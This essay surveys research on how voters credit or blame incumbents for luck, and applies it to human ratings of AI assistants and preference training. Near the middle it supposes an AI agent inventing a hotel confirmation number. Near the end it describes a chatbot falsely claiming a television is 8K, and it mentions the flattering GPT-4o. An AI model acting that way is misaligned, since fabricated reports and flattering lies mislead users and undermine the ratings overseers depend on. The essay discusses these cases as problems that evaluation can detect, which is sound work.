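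*How should we think about replicating observational studies*, the reply by Graham and colleagues, concedes that the evidence has weakened but says the critics overstate their case. Graham and colleagues object that the critics ran too many tests, gave too much weight to the new data, and misclassified the years 1980 to 1984. They count those years as new because the original study had no betting odds for them. But Fowler and Montagnes point out that Graham and colleagues' own plan had called those elections "in-sample", and on this point the critics have the better argument. Still, the critics are arguing against an effect of the original size, and there are too few new elections to rule out a much smaller one.

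In *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes*, Gelman (2022) doubts that the effect is exactly zero but expects it to be small and to vary from place to place. Fowler agrees that "false positive" is an imperfect shorthand. Gelman also questions whether such effects could be large. If football moves votes by 1.6 points, other irrelevant events presumably do too. Twenty independent effects of that size would together typically shift the result by about 7 points, and researchers would struggle to isolate any one of them.

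### A lottery in the laboratory

Researchers can never tell from real elections whether voters had some hidden reason for their reaction. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, therefore built a game in which they knew exactly what participants should do. It lasts 32 rounds, and in each round a "payer" gives the participant some money. Each payer's payments vary around a set average, between 950 and 1,450, with random noise of 400. After round 16, the participant either keeps the payer for the remaining rounds or replaces it with a new one chosen at random.

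The payer stands for an incumbent whose competence the voter never sees directly. If all types are equally likely, a new payer will give 1,200 per round on average, so a participant should keep the old one if its payments so far have averaged more than that. A single payment says little, but averaging 16 of them cuts the noise to a quarter. The best policy requires only arithmetic, and participants earn more if they follow it. (Huber, Hill and Lenz also used the game to study timing and framing.)

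In one experiment, some participants won or lost money in a lottery. The researchers told them the lottery had nothing to do with their payer. Even so, 79% of winners kept their payer, compared with 70% of those for whom the lottery changed nothing and 66% of losers. At least 13 in every 100 people would therefore have chosen differently after a win than after a loss.

The lottery experiment is better evidence of an irrational reaction than the studies of shark attacks or football. Participants could not have learned anything about the payer from the lottery, and random assignment rules out other differences between winners and losers. But replacing the payer is a gamble, and people who have just lost money may be more willing to gamble. If so, the lottery affected their decision by changing their appetite for risk rather than their opinion of the payer.

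The lottery does not fit Achen and Bartels's theory particularly well, though. They think people blame a leader for misfortune only if politicians or others persuade them to, and nobody in the game blamed the payer for the lottery. A simpler explanation is that people in a good mood approve of whatever is in front of them. Busby, Druckman and Fredendall found that irrelevant events can change people's mood and attitudes, but that the effects on political attitudes appear to be short-lived. A reaction that fades within days can affect an election only if the event happens just before the vote.

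Hart and Matthews argue that earlier experiments cut short the process by which people integrate and appraise a record. In eleven experiments that allowed this process, they found little support for blind retrospection. Participants gave too much weight to recent information but otherwise made reasonable use of what they saw, often by comparing a performance with others under the same conditions. They did this even when something other than the incumbent's work was affecting the results.

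The two sets of findings are compatible. People may handle evidence about a performance fairly well while still letting an unrelated win or loss affect their judgment. Hart and Matthews's results count against the broader view that voters add up their good and bad experiences and credit or blame the incumbent for the total. However, neither project reproduces an election campaign, in which opponents work hard to persuade voters that the incumbent caused a disaster such as a flood.

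### Why a sensible voter might react to a flood

Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that if voters do punish incumbents after disasters, they are not necessarily making a mistake. No government causes a hurricane, but a hurricane can reveal whether the government maintained the levees and organized a competent rescue, which voters may have no way to find out in a quiet year.

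An example with invented numbers shows how this can cost incumbents votes on average, even if voters never blame them for the weather. Suppose voters think there is a 70% chance that the mayor is competent and a 50% chance that the challenger is. Without a flood, they learn nothing new and keep the mayor. In a flood, a competent mayor's defenses hold 80% of the time and an incompetent mayor's 30%.

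The defenses hold in 65% of floods (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). When they do, the chance that the mayor is competent rises to 86% (0.56/0.65), and voters keep the mayor. When the defenses fail, as they do in the other 35% of floods, that chance drops to 40% (0.14/0.35), and voters choose the challenger. So mayors in this example lose after 35% of floods and never lose otherwise. A researcher comparing flooded towns with dry ones would see voters punishing mayors for rain, although every voter reasoned correctly.

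The same reasoning can help tell the theories apart. If voters start with only 40% confidence in the mayor, they will replace the mayor in a dry year. In a flood, the defenses hold half the time, and when they do, confidence rises to 64% and voters keep the mayor. Floods should therefore help incumbents who would otherwise lose, whereas blind retrospection predicts that floods hurt them too.

Evidence from India partly fits this account. In *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (2012), Shawn Cole, Andrew Healy and Eric Werker found that voters punished ruling parties for bad weather, but punished them less when the government responded vigorously, so voters were evidently paying attention to what the government did. The remaining punishment is harder to explain, because voters who judged only the response should have no general reason to turn against a government that responded well.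 They might have been punishing poor preparation before the disaster, or they might simply have resented the hardship.

This defense works for droughts, and perhaps for sharks, since hoteliers in 1916 may have concluded that Washington would not help them in a crisis. It works less well for windfalls. Earlier research by Justin Wolfers found that oil price rises helped governors of oil-producing states, but a boom is little evidence of a governor's skill. The defense does not work for football or for Huber, Hill and Lenz's lottery, which reveal nothing about the person being judged. The evidence from elections is poor for reactions that would be plainly irrational, and voters may have a reason for the reactions that more plausibly occur.

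### What luck does to accountability

Achen and Bartels argue that voters who mistake luck for skill make elections worse at both selecting and sanctioning leaders. If incumbents lose votes for bad luck, selection suffers because some able ones will lose office and some poor ones will keep it. How many depends on how close elections are, since a 3-point penalty would not unseat a mayor who would otherwise have won by 20.

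The effect of irrational voting on sanctioning is less clear, as Fowler and Montagnes note, citing theoretical work. A mayor who is certain to win has little reason to work hard, but if a storm could take away 10 points, the same mayor has a reason to build a larger margin. In a close race, luck has the opposite effect because it makes the result depend less on the mayor's effort. Irrational voting may therefore strengthen incentives for some politicians and weaken them for others.

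### Luck, delay and mood in ratings of AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a rater's mood, or luck unrelated to the task, changes ratings of AI responses, so any such effect is an inference from research on voters. The mechanism suggested by the lottery could easily operate there, though, because a thumbs-down takes only a second and may come from someone who has just missed a train.

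Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues tested the effect of delay directly in *Faster Is Not Always Better* (2018). People were more satisfied with a customer-service chatbot that paused before replying than with one that replied almost instantly, and the pause also made it seem more human. The chatbot was far simpler than current assistants, and people waiting for working code may be less patient.

A slow reply, unlike a football result, is relevant to how users rate a service, because it wastes their time. Whether they are wrong to mark the reply down depends on how the company uses the rating. A thumbs-down for slowness is accurate if the company wants to know whether people like the product. But if the company also uses the rating to train the model, it lowers the score of a response whose words had nothing to do with the delay. An outage in the middle of a conversation creates the same problem.

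Ashworth and colleagues' argument also applies to AI. Suppose an AI agent tries to book a hotel and the hotel's website is down. The agent did not cause the failure, but the user learns whether it reports the problem or invents a confirmation number. If it invents one, it deserves a bad rating, and the user might never have discovered this weakness if the website had worked. A company that discarded all ratings from failed tasks as bad luck would lose some of its most useful evidence.

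Pairwise comparison partly protects ratings from the rater's mood. If a bad mood takes half a point off both responses' scores, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the Bradley–Terry prediction. Thumbs feedback has no second response to cancel the effect. If the chance of a thumbs-up followed the same logistic curve, a response with a score of 1 would get one 73% of the time, but only 62% of the time after losing half a point. Pairwise comparison doesn't remove every effect of mood, because an irritable rater may also read less carefully or care more about brevity.

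Individual bad moods should average out over millions of ratings, but shared ones do not, for the same reason Fowler and Hall's placebo tests failed so often. If an outage or grim news gives a million thumbs ratings from one week a correlation of just 0.001 with one another, then by the formula for the beach counties they carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ratings. A company that launched a new model that week and compared its ratings with the previous week's could easily mistake the outage's effect for a worse model. Randomly assigning users to the old and new models during the same week would largely solve this.

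An experiment could borrow Huber, Hill and Lenz's lottery to test whether luck affects ratings of AI. Researchers would give each rater a small sum, let a lottery add to it, reduce it or leave it alone, and explain that the result had nothing to do with the AI. Raters would then judge responses whose quality experts had already assessed. Half would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to single responses, and half would choose between pairs. If mood is the mechanism, a win should raise approval of single responses but have little effect on choices between pairs. Another group could answer a question about the lottery just before rating, to see whether noticing the source of a good mood removes its effect.

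The experiment would need about 180 raters per group, each giving one rating, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 79% and 66%. For a difference of 2 percentage points, closer to what the football dispute suggests outside the laboratory, it would need about 8,200 per group. Few university researchers could afford to pay that many raters, but a company with millions of users could run a version in an afternoon by adding a random delay of a few seconds to some responses without changing their text.

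## Dividing responsibility among several causes

Officeholders deserve no credit for a football score or a lottery win, but government is partly responsible for most of what voters care about, which makes credit harder to assign. Unemployment in Ohio depends on the governor, the president, Congress, the central bank and the demand for cars. A voter who gives the governor all the credit for a fall in unemployment makes an attribution error, which means crediting or blaming someone for an outcome that had another cause.

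### Governors and the price of oil

American governors make a good test case because a national boom or recession reaches all fifty states at once and no governor controls it. In *Are Voters Rational?*, Wolfers (2002) found that voters judge their state's economy relative to the national one, which removes some of the effect of luck from their judgments. But voters in oil-producing states tended to reelect their governors when oil prices rose and to remove them when prices fell.

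Wolfers concludes that voters are "quasi-rational" and follow a rule of thumb, subtracting the national result from their state's. Suppose the national economy grows by 2%, and a jump in oil prices lifts growth in Texas to 5% with no help from the governor. Voters who subtract the national figure still credit the governor with 3 percentage points of growth. To judge the governor correctly, they would have to compare Texas with other oil states.

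The rule also fails in states whose economies swing more than the nation's. If such a state grows by 6% when the nation grows by 4%, and shrinks by 3% when the nation shrinks by 2%, its governor looks better than average in the boom and worse in the recession without having caused either difference. Wolfers found that voters in these states reelect incumbents in national booms and remove them in national recessions.

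Leigh and Wolfers (2002), in *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, a short article written for that year's elections, blame voters' errors on what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining a result by the person in charge and neglecting the circumstances. They add that company boards do the same when they pay a chief executive for good luck. But they report that, across every governor's race since the Second World War, voters showed no general tendency to punish governors for a national downturn.

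Australian voters seem to adjust less. Leigh and McLeish (2009), in *Are State Elections Affected by the National Economy?*, studied 191 state elections and found that each extra percentage point of unemployment cut the incumbent's chance of reelection by 3% to 5%. They split unemployment into luck (the rate in other states) and competence (the state's own rate relative to the rest of the country). Voters who adjusted fully would have ignored luck, but it affected reelection as much as competence did.

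Other American research suggests that voters judge governors more competently. Cohen and King's *Relative Unemployment and Gubernatorial Popularity* found that governors' approval ratings depend on how state unemployment compares with the national rate. Ebeid and Rodden's *Economic Geography and Economic Voting* found that the economy matters less to governors' election results in states that depend on farming and natural resources. We would expect this if voters there know that governors don't set the price of wheat, but it is hard to reconcile with Wolfers's findings on oil states.

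Voters learning about a governor's competence doesn't easily explain why votes in oil states follow the direction of the oil price. By the reasoning of *Learning about voter rationality*, an oil shock might test a governor as a flood tests a mayor, but such a test should help the governors who pass it and hurt those who fail. National elections raise a similar problem. A paper from FMG (2020), a finance research centre at the London School of Economics, found that incumbents tend to lose elections after crude oil prices rise, and that the winners tend to come from the opposite end of the political spectrum. Since this happens to incumbents on both the left and the right, voters are probably not choosing a party for its energy policy.

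### Who controls what

Subtracting the national average helps only if voters know which officials control the rest. Caplan, Crampton and colleagues, in *Systematically Biased Beliefs about Political Influence*, tested this in 2008 by putting the same 16 questions to 1,215 members of the American public and 673 political scientists who specialize in American politics. Each question asked how much influence one part of government had over one outcome, on a scale from 1 (very influential) to 4 (not at all influential). These are the average answers for three of the five outcomes:

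| Outcome | Part of government | Public | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Federal Reserve | 1.58 | 1.39 |
| Economy | Congress | 1.66 | 1.87 |
| Economy | President | 1.78 | 1.88 |
| Economy | State and local | 1.95 | 2.41 |
| Public schools | State and local | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Public schools | Congress | 2.19 | 2.62 |
| Public schools | President | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| Federal budget | Congress | 1.47 | 1.16 |
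| Federal budget | President | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Federal budget | Federal Reserve | 1.99 | 2.98 |

The two groups differed significantly on 15 of the 16 questions, and on 11 of those the public saw more influence than the experts. Political scientists are richer and more Democratic than the public, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the gaps. The response rates were low (14.6% for the public and 26% for the experts). Caplan and colleagues also presume that the experts are right, which is a reasonable assumption but could be wrong.

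The table also reflects better on voters than the paper's title suggests. The public ranks the parts of government in the same order as the experts for all three outcomes and for the Iraq war. For crime, the only difference is that the public swaps Congress and the Supreme Court. People seem to know roughly which parts matter most, but they spread the responsibility too evenly.

Spreading responsibility too evenly still does harm. Voters who overrate the president's control of schools may remove an able president over poor teaching. Caplan and colleagues compare this to a company that fires its chief executive after any day on which the share price falls. Chief executives would have a very strong incentive to succeed, but the company would lose many good ones, and the rest would sacrifice long-term results to keep the price up. Blaming the wrong official can be worse. If voters blame Congress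 for a war that the president runs, a president from the other party could gain by prolonging it. Caplan and colleagues also cite research from Houston, where many voters blamed the mayor for flood policy that the county government controlled.

Voters can see who is responsible more easily in some political systems than in others. When one party holds a majority and governs alone, voters know whom to blame for a recession. A government that has a coalition partner or faces a hostile upper house can shift the blame. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, called this difference clarity of responsibility and used it to explain why studies comparing countries had found only weak and inconsistent effects of the economy on votes. They found that the economy affected votes where responsibility was clear, but not where it was unclear.

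Powell and Whitten's measure relied mostly on lasting institutions, but clarity of responsibility can change from one election to the next. A follow-up, *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, therefore added shorter-term factors to its index. Countries with clear responsibility also differ in many other ways that could affect how people vote, so comparing countries cannot establish whether clarity causes the differences in voting. Even voters who know exactly which party governs may unfairly blame it for a worldwide recession.

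### Blame and party loyalty

When it is unclear who is responsible for an outcome, party loyalty can influence whom people credit or blame. Caplan and colleagues summarize earlier research showing that a governing party's supporters credit it for good outcomes and excuse it for bad ones, while its opponents do the reverse. They point out that these two views of the party's responsibility can't both be right.

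Surveys alone cannot show whether loyalty to a party makes people excuse it, since people may support the party because they already think it blameless. James Tilley and Sara Hobolt therefore ran survey experiments in Britain, reported in *Is the Government to Blame?* (2011), to separate loyalty's effect on how well people think things have gone from its effect on whom they hold responsible. Loyalty had pervasive effects on judgments of responsibility and somewhat weaker effects on judgments of performance.

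This limits what giving voters better facts can achieve. A loyal voter who accepts that hospital waiting lists have grown can still blame the previous government, the doctors or a flu epidemic, and a more accurate figure won't change that. In a federal system there is always another official to blame. In *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?*, the political scientist Adam Brown applied the idea to American states, where a voter can blame a weak economy on the governor or the president, whichever belongs to the other party.

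### Do voters benchmark?

Benchmarking means judging a performance against others that faced the same conditions. Its advantage is that voters don't need to understand those conditions. Someone who doesn't know how a global recession works can still notice that a neighboring country came through it better.

Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*, argued that voters in many democracies judge their government by comparing their country's economy with those of other countries. The researchers split each country's economic growth into an international part and a domestic part, and found that voters held governments more accountable for the domestic part. Growth relative to other countries affected votes up to twice as much as plain national growth did. Their tests suggest that journalists make the comparison when they report on the economy, and that voters get it from the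 news. Kayser and Peress don't think voters study foreign statistics themselves.

Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville disputed the finding in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?* (2019). The difficulty is partly one of algebra. Let D be a country's growth and W growth abroad. A benchmarking study estimates

vote = a + b(D − W) + cW

which can be rearranged as

vote = a + bD + (c − b)W

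If voters benchmark, faster growth abroad must hurt the incumbent when growth at home stays the same, so c must be smaller than b. A large b shows only that voters care about growth at home. It also isn't enough for b to be statistically significant while c is not. Suppose b is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2, and c is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.25. Only b is then clearly above zero. But if the two errors are independent, the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.32, so the data can't show whether voters benchmark. Arel-Bundock and colleagues examined this difference and found little evidence for benchmarking. Kayser and Peress later published a response defending their own conclusion.

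The experiments by Hart and Matthews suggest that people readily benchmark when they are shown a comparison. The dispute is about whether real voters get such a comparison and use it. Voters who do make comparisons may also choose poor ones, as Texans would if they compared their state with Vermont. *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026) asked people in Mexico which municipalities they would want theirs compared with, and found that they preferred nearby ones. That is a sensible choice if the aim is to hold the weather and the regional economy constant, though neighbors may also share bad policies.

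### When an assistant gets it wrong

Suppose a sales manager gives an AI assistant a spreadsheet and asks for last quarter's revenue, and the total is wrong. The model may have reasoned badly, or the manager may not have said whether to include tax. The tool that reads spreadsheets may have dropped a column. The file may have had no figures for March, or been so disorganized that a good accountant would have struggled too. Whatever the cause, the manager sees only a wrong total and has the same thumbs-down button to report it.

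Often there is no single correct way to divide the blame. If the request was ambiguous and the model guessed when it should have asked, either a clearer request or a better model would have prevented the error, so their shares of the blame need not add up to 100%. But to choose a model, the company only needs to know whether another model would have done better with the same request, file and tools, which is a benchmarking question.

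There is little direct evidence on how users of current assistants divide blame between themselves and the model, so this paragraph draws inferences from research on voters. A chat window combines the work of the model, the search engine and the file reader into one reply, which makes responsibility look clear even when it isn't. Users will probably blame the model for some failures of its tools, as Houston's voters blamed their mayor. Loyalty could have the opposite effect, because people who like an assistant may decide that they phrased the question badly. People who distrust AI may blame the model for the same failure.

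Researchers could test both guesses by giving people an assistant whose errors come from a source the researchers chose, such as a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction, and asking them to divide 100 points of blame between themselves, the model and everything else. Half the participants would see a log showing which step failed. If clarity matters, those participants should assign more of the blame to the actual source. If loyalty matters, fans and sceptics should still interpret the same log differently.

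Unlike voters, companies can test what caused an error by running the task again with one thing changed. For example, if restoring a column that the tool dropped corrects the total, the tool was at fault.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Task difficulty can mislead a company even when every user judges every response fairly. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 tasks and users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to every response:

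| | Easy tasks | Approved | Hard tasks | Approved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 75% | 200 | 40% | 68% |
| Model B | 200 | 80% | 800 | 50% | 56% |

Users approve 600 of Model A's responses on easy tasks and 80 on hard ones, for an overall approval rate of 68%. They approve 160 of Model B's responses on easy tasks and 400 on hard ones, for an overall rate of 56%. B is better at both easy and hard tasks, but its overall rate is 12 points lower because most of its tasks were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If B had received A's mix of tasks, users would have approved 74% of its responses, 6 points more than A's.

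Model A is like an oil-state governor during a boom. The uneven mix is also likely in practice. People may save their hardest problems for the model they trust most, or a company may save money by sending only difficult requests to its strongest model. In either case, the better model's rating falls because its reputation brings it harder problems.

Pairwise comparison removes this error, because both models answer the same prompt. This example assumes that a rater who would approve of only one response chooses that one, and that the two approvals are independent within each type of task. On an easy prompt, the chance that only B's response earns approval is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, and the chance that only A's does is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. B therefore wins 57% of the easy comparisons in which only one response earns approval. On hard prompts the chances are 30% and 20%, so B wins 60% of such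 comparisons and comes out ahead whatever the mix of prompts.

Thumbs feedback has no such protection. A million ratings with the same mix of tasks would still give the 12-point error, only with a smaller margin of uncertainty. A company could correct the totals if it knew how hard each task was, but difficulty is often hard to measure. Random assignment is again safer, because it gives each model about the same share of hard requests. A reward model trained on thumbs data can also correct some of the error, because its input includes the prompt and it can learn that certain kinds of question get few approvals whatever the answer.

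Pairwise comparison also has limits. If model A were better at easy tasks and model B at hard ones, the winner would still depend on which prompts people happened to submit. The two models must also face the same conditions. If a web search fails for one and works for the other, the rater will prefer the luckier model.

### What raters believe an agent can do

Even when conditions are identical, raters may judge a response partly by what they think the model is capable of. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched 15 pairs of short videos and said which driving they preferred. In each pair, the car drove legally along the same route for the same length of time, but faster in one video and more cautiously in the other.

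Before this, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small by the usual standard. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one.

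The evidence is weaker than the p-value alone suggests. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final comparison used 46 people per group, counting only answers in which they reported extremely high confidence. The result is still a direct observation that beliefs about an agent change the preferences people give for training it, in a pairwise comparison that held the route constant.

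Such raters are not necessarily mistaken. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a skilled driver and worse for a clumsy one. In a simplified version, the inland road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth +10 if the car then drives well and −10 if it doesn't. If the car has a probability p of driving well, the cliff road is worth 20p − 10 on average. A rater who believes p is 80% values the cliff road at +6 and prefers it. If p is really 40%, the cliff road is worth −2, and training on the rater's preference teaches the car to take it when the inland road would be better.

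The relevant skill is the one the agent will have after training, which the rater has to guess. Dandekar and colleagues prove, for a simple case with noiseless preferences, that if a rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward. The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 lowers expected reward by at most 10.

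They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with cliffs, using artificial raters who held right or wrong beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, it earned an average return of 7.92 if its raters believed this and 3.47 if they assumed it moved at random half the time. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. At the other level, 10%, agents did better with raters who wrongly assumed they never moved at random, earning 3.11 against 1.47.

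Extending this to chat assistants is an inference, but a plausible one. A rater who thinks a model is bad at arithmetic may prefer the response that recommends a calculator, and training on that choice would discourage the model from doing sums it can now do well. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits and showing them its latest behavior as training proceeds. The second suggestion is probably more useful for assistants that improve every few months, because a rater's opinion may be based on a model the company has already replaced.

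## Judging the whole by its most recent part

A voter who has worked out which results to credit to the governor still has to combine four years of them into one judgment. Research summarized by YouGov (2012) suggests that voters in American presidential elections mostly ignore booms and busts in the first three years of a term and respond mainly to growth in the six months before the election.

Recency bias means giving the latest part of a record more weight than it warrants as evidence. But a president who spent two years learning the job will probably govern a second term more like year four than year one, so a voter trying to select the better candidate has a reason to give year four more weight. To show that voters are making a mistake, researchers need a standard other than equal weighting, such as voters' own goals.

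### What voters mean to judge

Voters surveyed for *Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) said that they judged a president on all four years roughly equally, with only a little more weight on recent ones. If so, they don't intend to give the final year as much weight as they usually do in elections, and they don't seem to know that they do it.

To find out why, Healy and Lenz showed people graphs of the economy in each year of a president's term, without naming the president, and asked them to rate the economy over the whole term. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz 2014) describes more than two dozen studies of this kind. Participants gave extra weight to the final year even though they had just seen the others, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

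Healy and Lenz blame what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls attribute substitution, in which people answer a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing. Voters want to know how much the economy grew over the term. News reports rarely give that figure but constantly give the latest one, so voters use that instead. In Kahneman's best-known example, patients remembered a colonoscopy as less painful if it ended with an extra period of mild pain, even though this added to the total pain.

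Suppose the economy grows by 4%, 3%, 3% and 0% in the four years of one presidency, and by 0%, 0%, 1% and 4% in another. Total growth is about 10% under the first president and 5% under the second, but a voter who looks only at the final year will prefer the second.

When Healy and Lenz gave participants total growth over the term, the emphasis on the final year disappeared. Giving voters facts about their politicians worked much less well in the Metaketa trials. One likely reason is that Healy and Lenz's participants wanted the number they were given, and it answered the question they had just been asked. The experiments also left out parties and campaigns, so a real voter who saw the same number might still find a reason to ignore it.

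Lenz looked for the same habit in the YouGov poll, taken during Barack Obama's first term. Respondents used a four-point scale to rate the national economy in 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days", and over the whole period since 2008. With the other ratings held constant, respondents who rated "these days" one point better rated the whole period 0.44 points better on average, compared with 0.15 points for a one-point better rating of 2011. Lenz warns that some people may have taken "these days" to cover much of the term, and that a poll like this can't establish cause. But the result held after adjusting for party and approval of Obama.

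Dieter Stiers, Ruth Dassonneville and Michael Lewis-Beck argue in *The Abiding Voter* (2020) that voters look back further and base their evaluations on a long period. Hellwig and Marinova's survey also fits poorly with the idea that people completely substitute the latest trend for the whole record. Most people asked about Obama's whole term correctly said that unemployment had risen, even though it had recently been falling.

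Both sides could be partly right. Healy and Lenz explain how voters react to economic growth, which few people track. A voter may have no idea how fast the economy grew in a president's second year and still be angry about a war or a health law from that year. That anger can last until the election without the voter having to add anything up.

Lenz borrows Achen and Bartels's comparison of the American system to musical chairs. He argues that if the financial crisis had struck in 2009 instead of 2008, John McCain might well have beaten Obama. That is plausible, but judging presidents on total growth would only partly fix the problem. The crisis would still have appeared in some president's four-year total, and a president who took office in January 2009 would have been no more responsible for it.

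### What ignoring the early record costs

Huber, Hill and Lenz tested whether people give recent payments more weight in their payment game, where participants keep or replace a payer after 16 rounds. Some participants learned about this choice early and others late. Those who learned late gave later payments about 1.8 times the weight of earlier ones. One possible reason is that people who expect to judge the payer start keeping a rough tally, while the others have to reconstruct one. Huber, Hill and Lenz call the experiment underpowered, meaning that it had too few participants to measure such an effect reliably.

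In a separate experiment, asking participants how satisfied they were with the payer led them to give more weight to its later payments and less to its average payment. A question about satisfaction seems to prompt people to report how they feel now, which is a poor guide to which payer will pay them more.

The game also allows an exact calculation of what recency bias costs. With noise of 400 in each payment, averaging n payments leaves a standard error of 400/√n, which is 100 for all 16 rounds and 200 for the last four. If true averages are equally likely to fall anywhere between 950 and 1,450, their variance is 500²/12, or about 20,800. The share of the variation in observed averages that reflects real differences between payers is then

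20,800 / (20,800 + 400²/n)

This share is 68% for all 16 rounds and 34% for the last four, so someone who ignores the first 12 is looking mostly at noise.

The damage to decisions is smaller, because many payers are so good or so bad that even poor evidence is enough to choose correctly. If the noise follows a bell curve, a participant who uses all 16 payments makes the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 72% for one who uses only the last four. Using the full record earns about 53 more per remaining round than choosing at random, and using the last four payments earns about 36 more.

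A milder bias reduces accuracy very little. Giving later payments 1.8 times the weight raises the standard error only from 100 to 104, whether "later" means the last eight payments or the last four. If the last four count three times as much as the others, roughly the ratio in Lenz's poll, the standard error is 115 and the share reflecting real quality is 61%. So a judge can show a clear recency bias in an experiment and lose almost no accuracy, provided they still give the early record some weight.

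This reassurance holds only if the payer cannot respond to how it is judged. A government that knows voters care most about the final year can stimulate the economy just before the election, making that year an unfair sample of the term.

### The last turn of a conversation

Like a voter judging an incumbent's whole term, a user who rates a whole conversation with an AI assistant has to combine many parts into one judgment. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked paid raters to chat with one of four early chatbots, which replied six times. After each reply, raters marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they scored the chatbot from 1 to 5. When the researchers used the ratings of individual replies to predict the final score, later replies generally counted for more. Smith and colleagues suggest recency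 bias as a possible explanation.

Raters could also produce this pattern without any bias. The first exchanges were mostly greetings like "Hi, how are you?", which tell raters little about a chatbot, so they could reasonably give more weight to what followed. The study also had only about 68 final scores per chatbot, which is not many for separating the influence of six replies.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) found a similar pattern in film recommendations. The study used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and outside annotators rated the recommender as if it were a computer system. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than success in earlier turns did. About 11% of the annotators' comments explaining their ratings mentioned success at the end,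 such as a good suggestion after several failures.

Here too, the annotators may have been right. The conversation was meant to find a film, so if the person accepts the last suggestion, the last turn is the conversation's result as well as its most recent part. Growth in a president's fourth year is not the result of the whole term in this way, because incomes at the end of the term depend on growth in all four years.

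Liu, Zhou and Wilson (2021), in *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics*, found hardly any difference between giving more weight to early replies and giving more weight to late ones. They scored each reply in a collection of conversations between people, combined the scores in several ways, and checked how often the result agreed with participants' satisfaction. Agreement was 0.532 whether early or late replies counted more, and 0.533 when all replies counted equally. The best method, which counted only the highest-scoring reply, reached 0.541.

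Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that early replies may matter less, because only the late-weighted score was significantly better than a random baseline. But the two scores, 0.5315 and 0.5319, are too close to support that conclusion. Their result is also only weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because they scored each reply by how many words it shared with a reference answer, a crude measure that could easily miss a real effect. In another of their collections, this method picked the reply users preferred only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

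Researchers in these studies have therefore observed final-turn effects in ratings of conversations, but they haven't shown that these effects are errors. A better test would put the same mistake near the start of some conversations and near the end of others, with everything else unchanged. If raters punished the late mistake but forgave the early one, even though it had done just as much harm, that would be recency bias in the strict sense.

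The chatbots in these studies were also far weaker than current assistants. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent conversations, in which 90 people planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with AI assistants and rated 6,474 individual replies. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, wherever in the conversation they occur. This would fit Liu and colleagues' result for the single best reply, and Kahneman's finding that patients judged pain by its peak as well as its end.

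Recency bias probably matters more in long jobs than in short chats. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to reorganize a company's files, and its user may see only a positive final message. This difference between long jobs and short chats is inferred from research on voters, but the inference is reasonable because the participants who saw Healy and Lenz's graphs had far less information to combine than someone reviewing an agent's work.

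### Rating advice before acting on it

Even a rating that gives each part of a conversation the right weight can come too early, as when a user rates advice about a lease months before the landlord objects. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had put too much weight on such short-term feedback when it trained the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a way to move the rating past the consequences without waiting for them. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main test, a simulated online shop, it works like this:

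1. A chatbot answers a shopper's questions about three products. It can see a table of their features, and the shopper can't.
2. The shopper picks a product or buys nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether a television has the resolution the shopper needed.
4. A judge sees the outcome as well as the conversation, and chooses the better of two conversations.
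5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices.

Ordinary preference-based training leaves out the third step, so the judge has to guess the outcome. The trouble is that the chatbot's own words influence the guess. In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects

Σ P(outcome, as the user now believes) × value of outcome

while a hindsight rating reflects

Σ P(outcome, according to the world model) × value of outcome

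Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, but none of the three on sale is 8K. A suitable television is worth 0.8 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a chatbot falsely claims that one of the three is 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true, the shopper expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.62. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. Immediate ratings therefore favor the lie, but ratings given after the shopper knows the outcome favor honesty, because the unsuitable television is worth −1.

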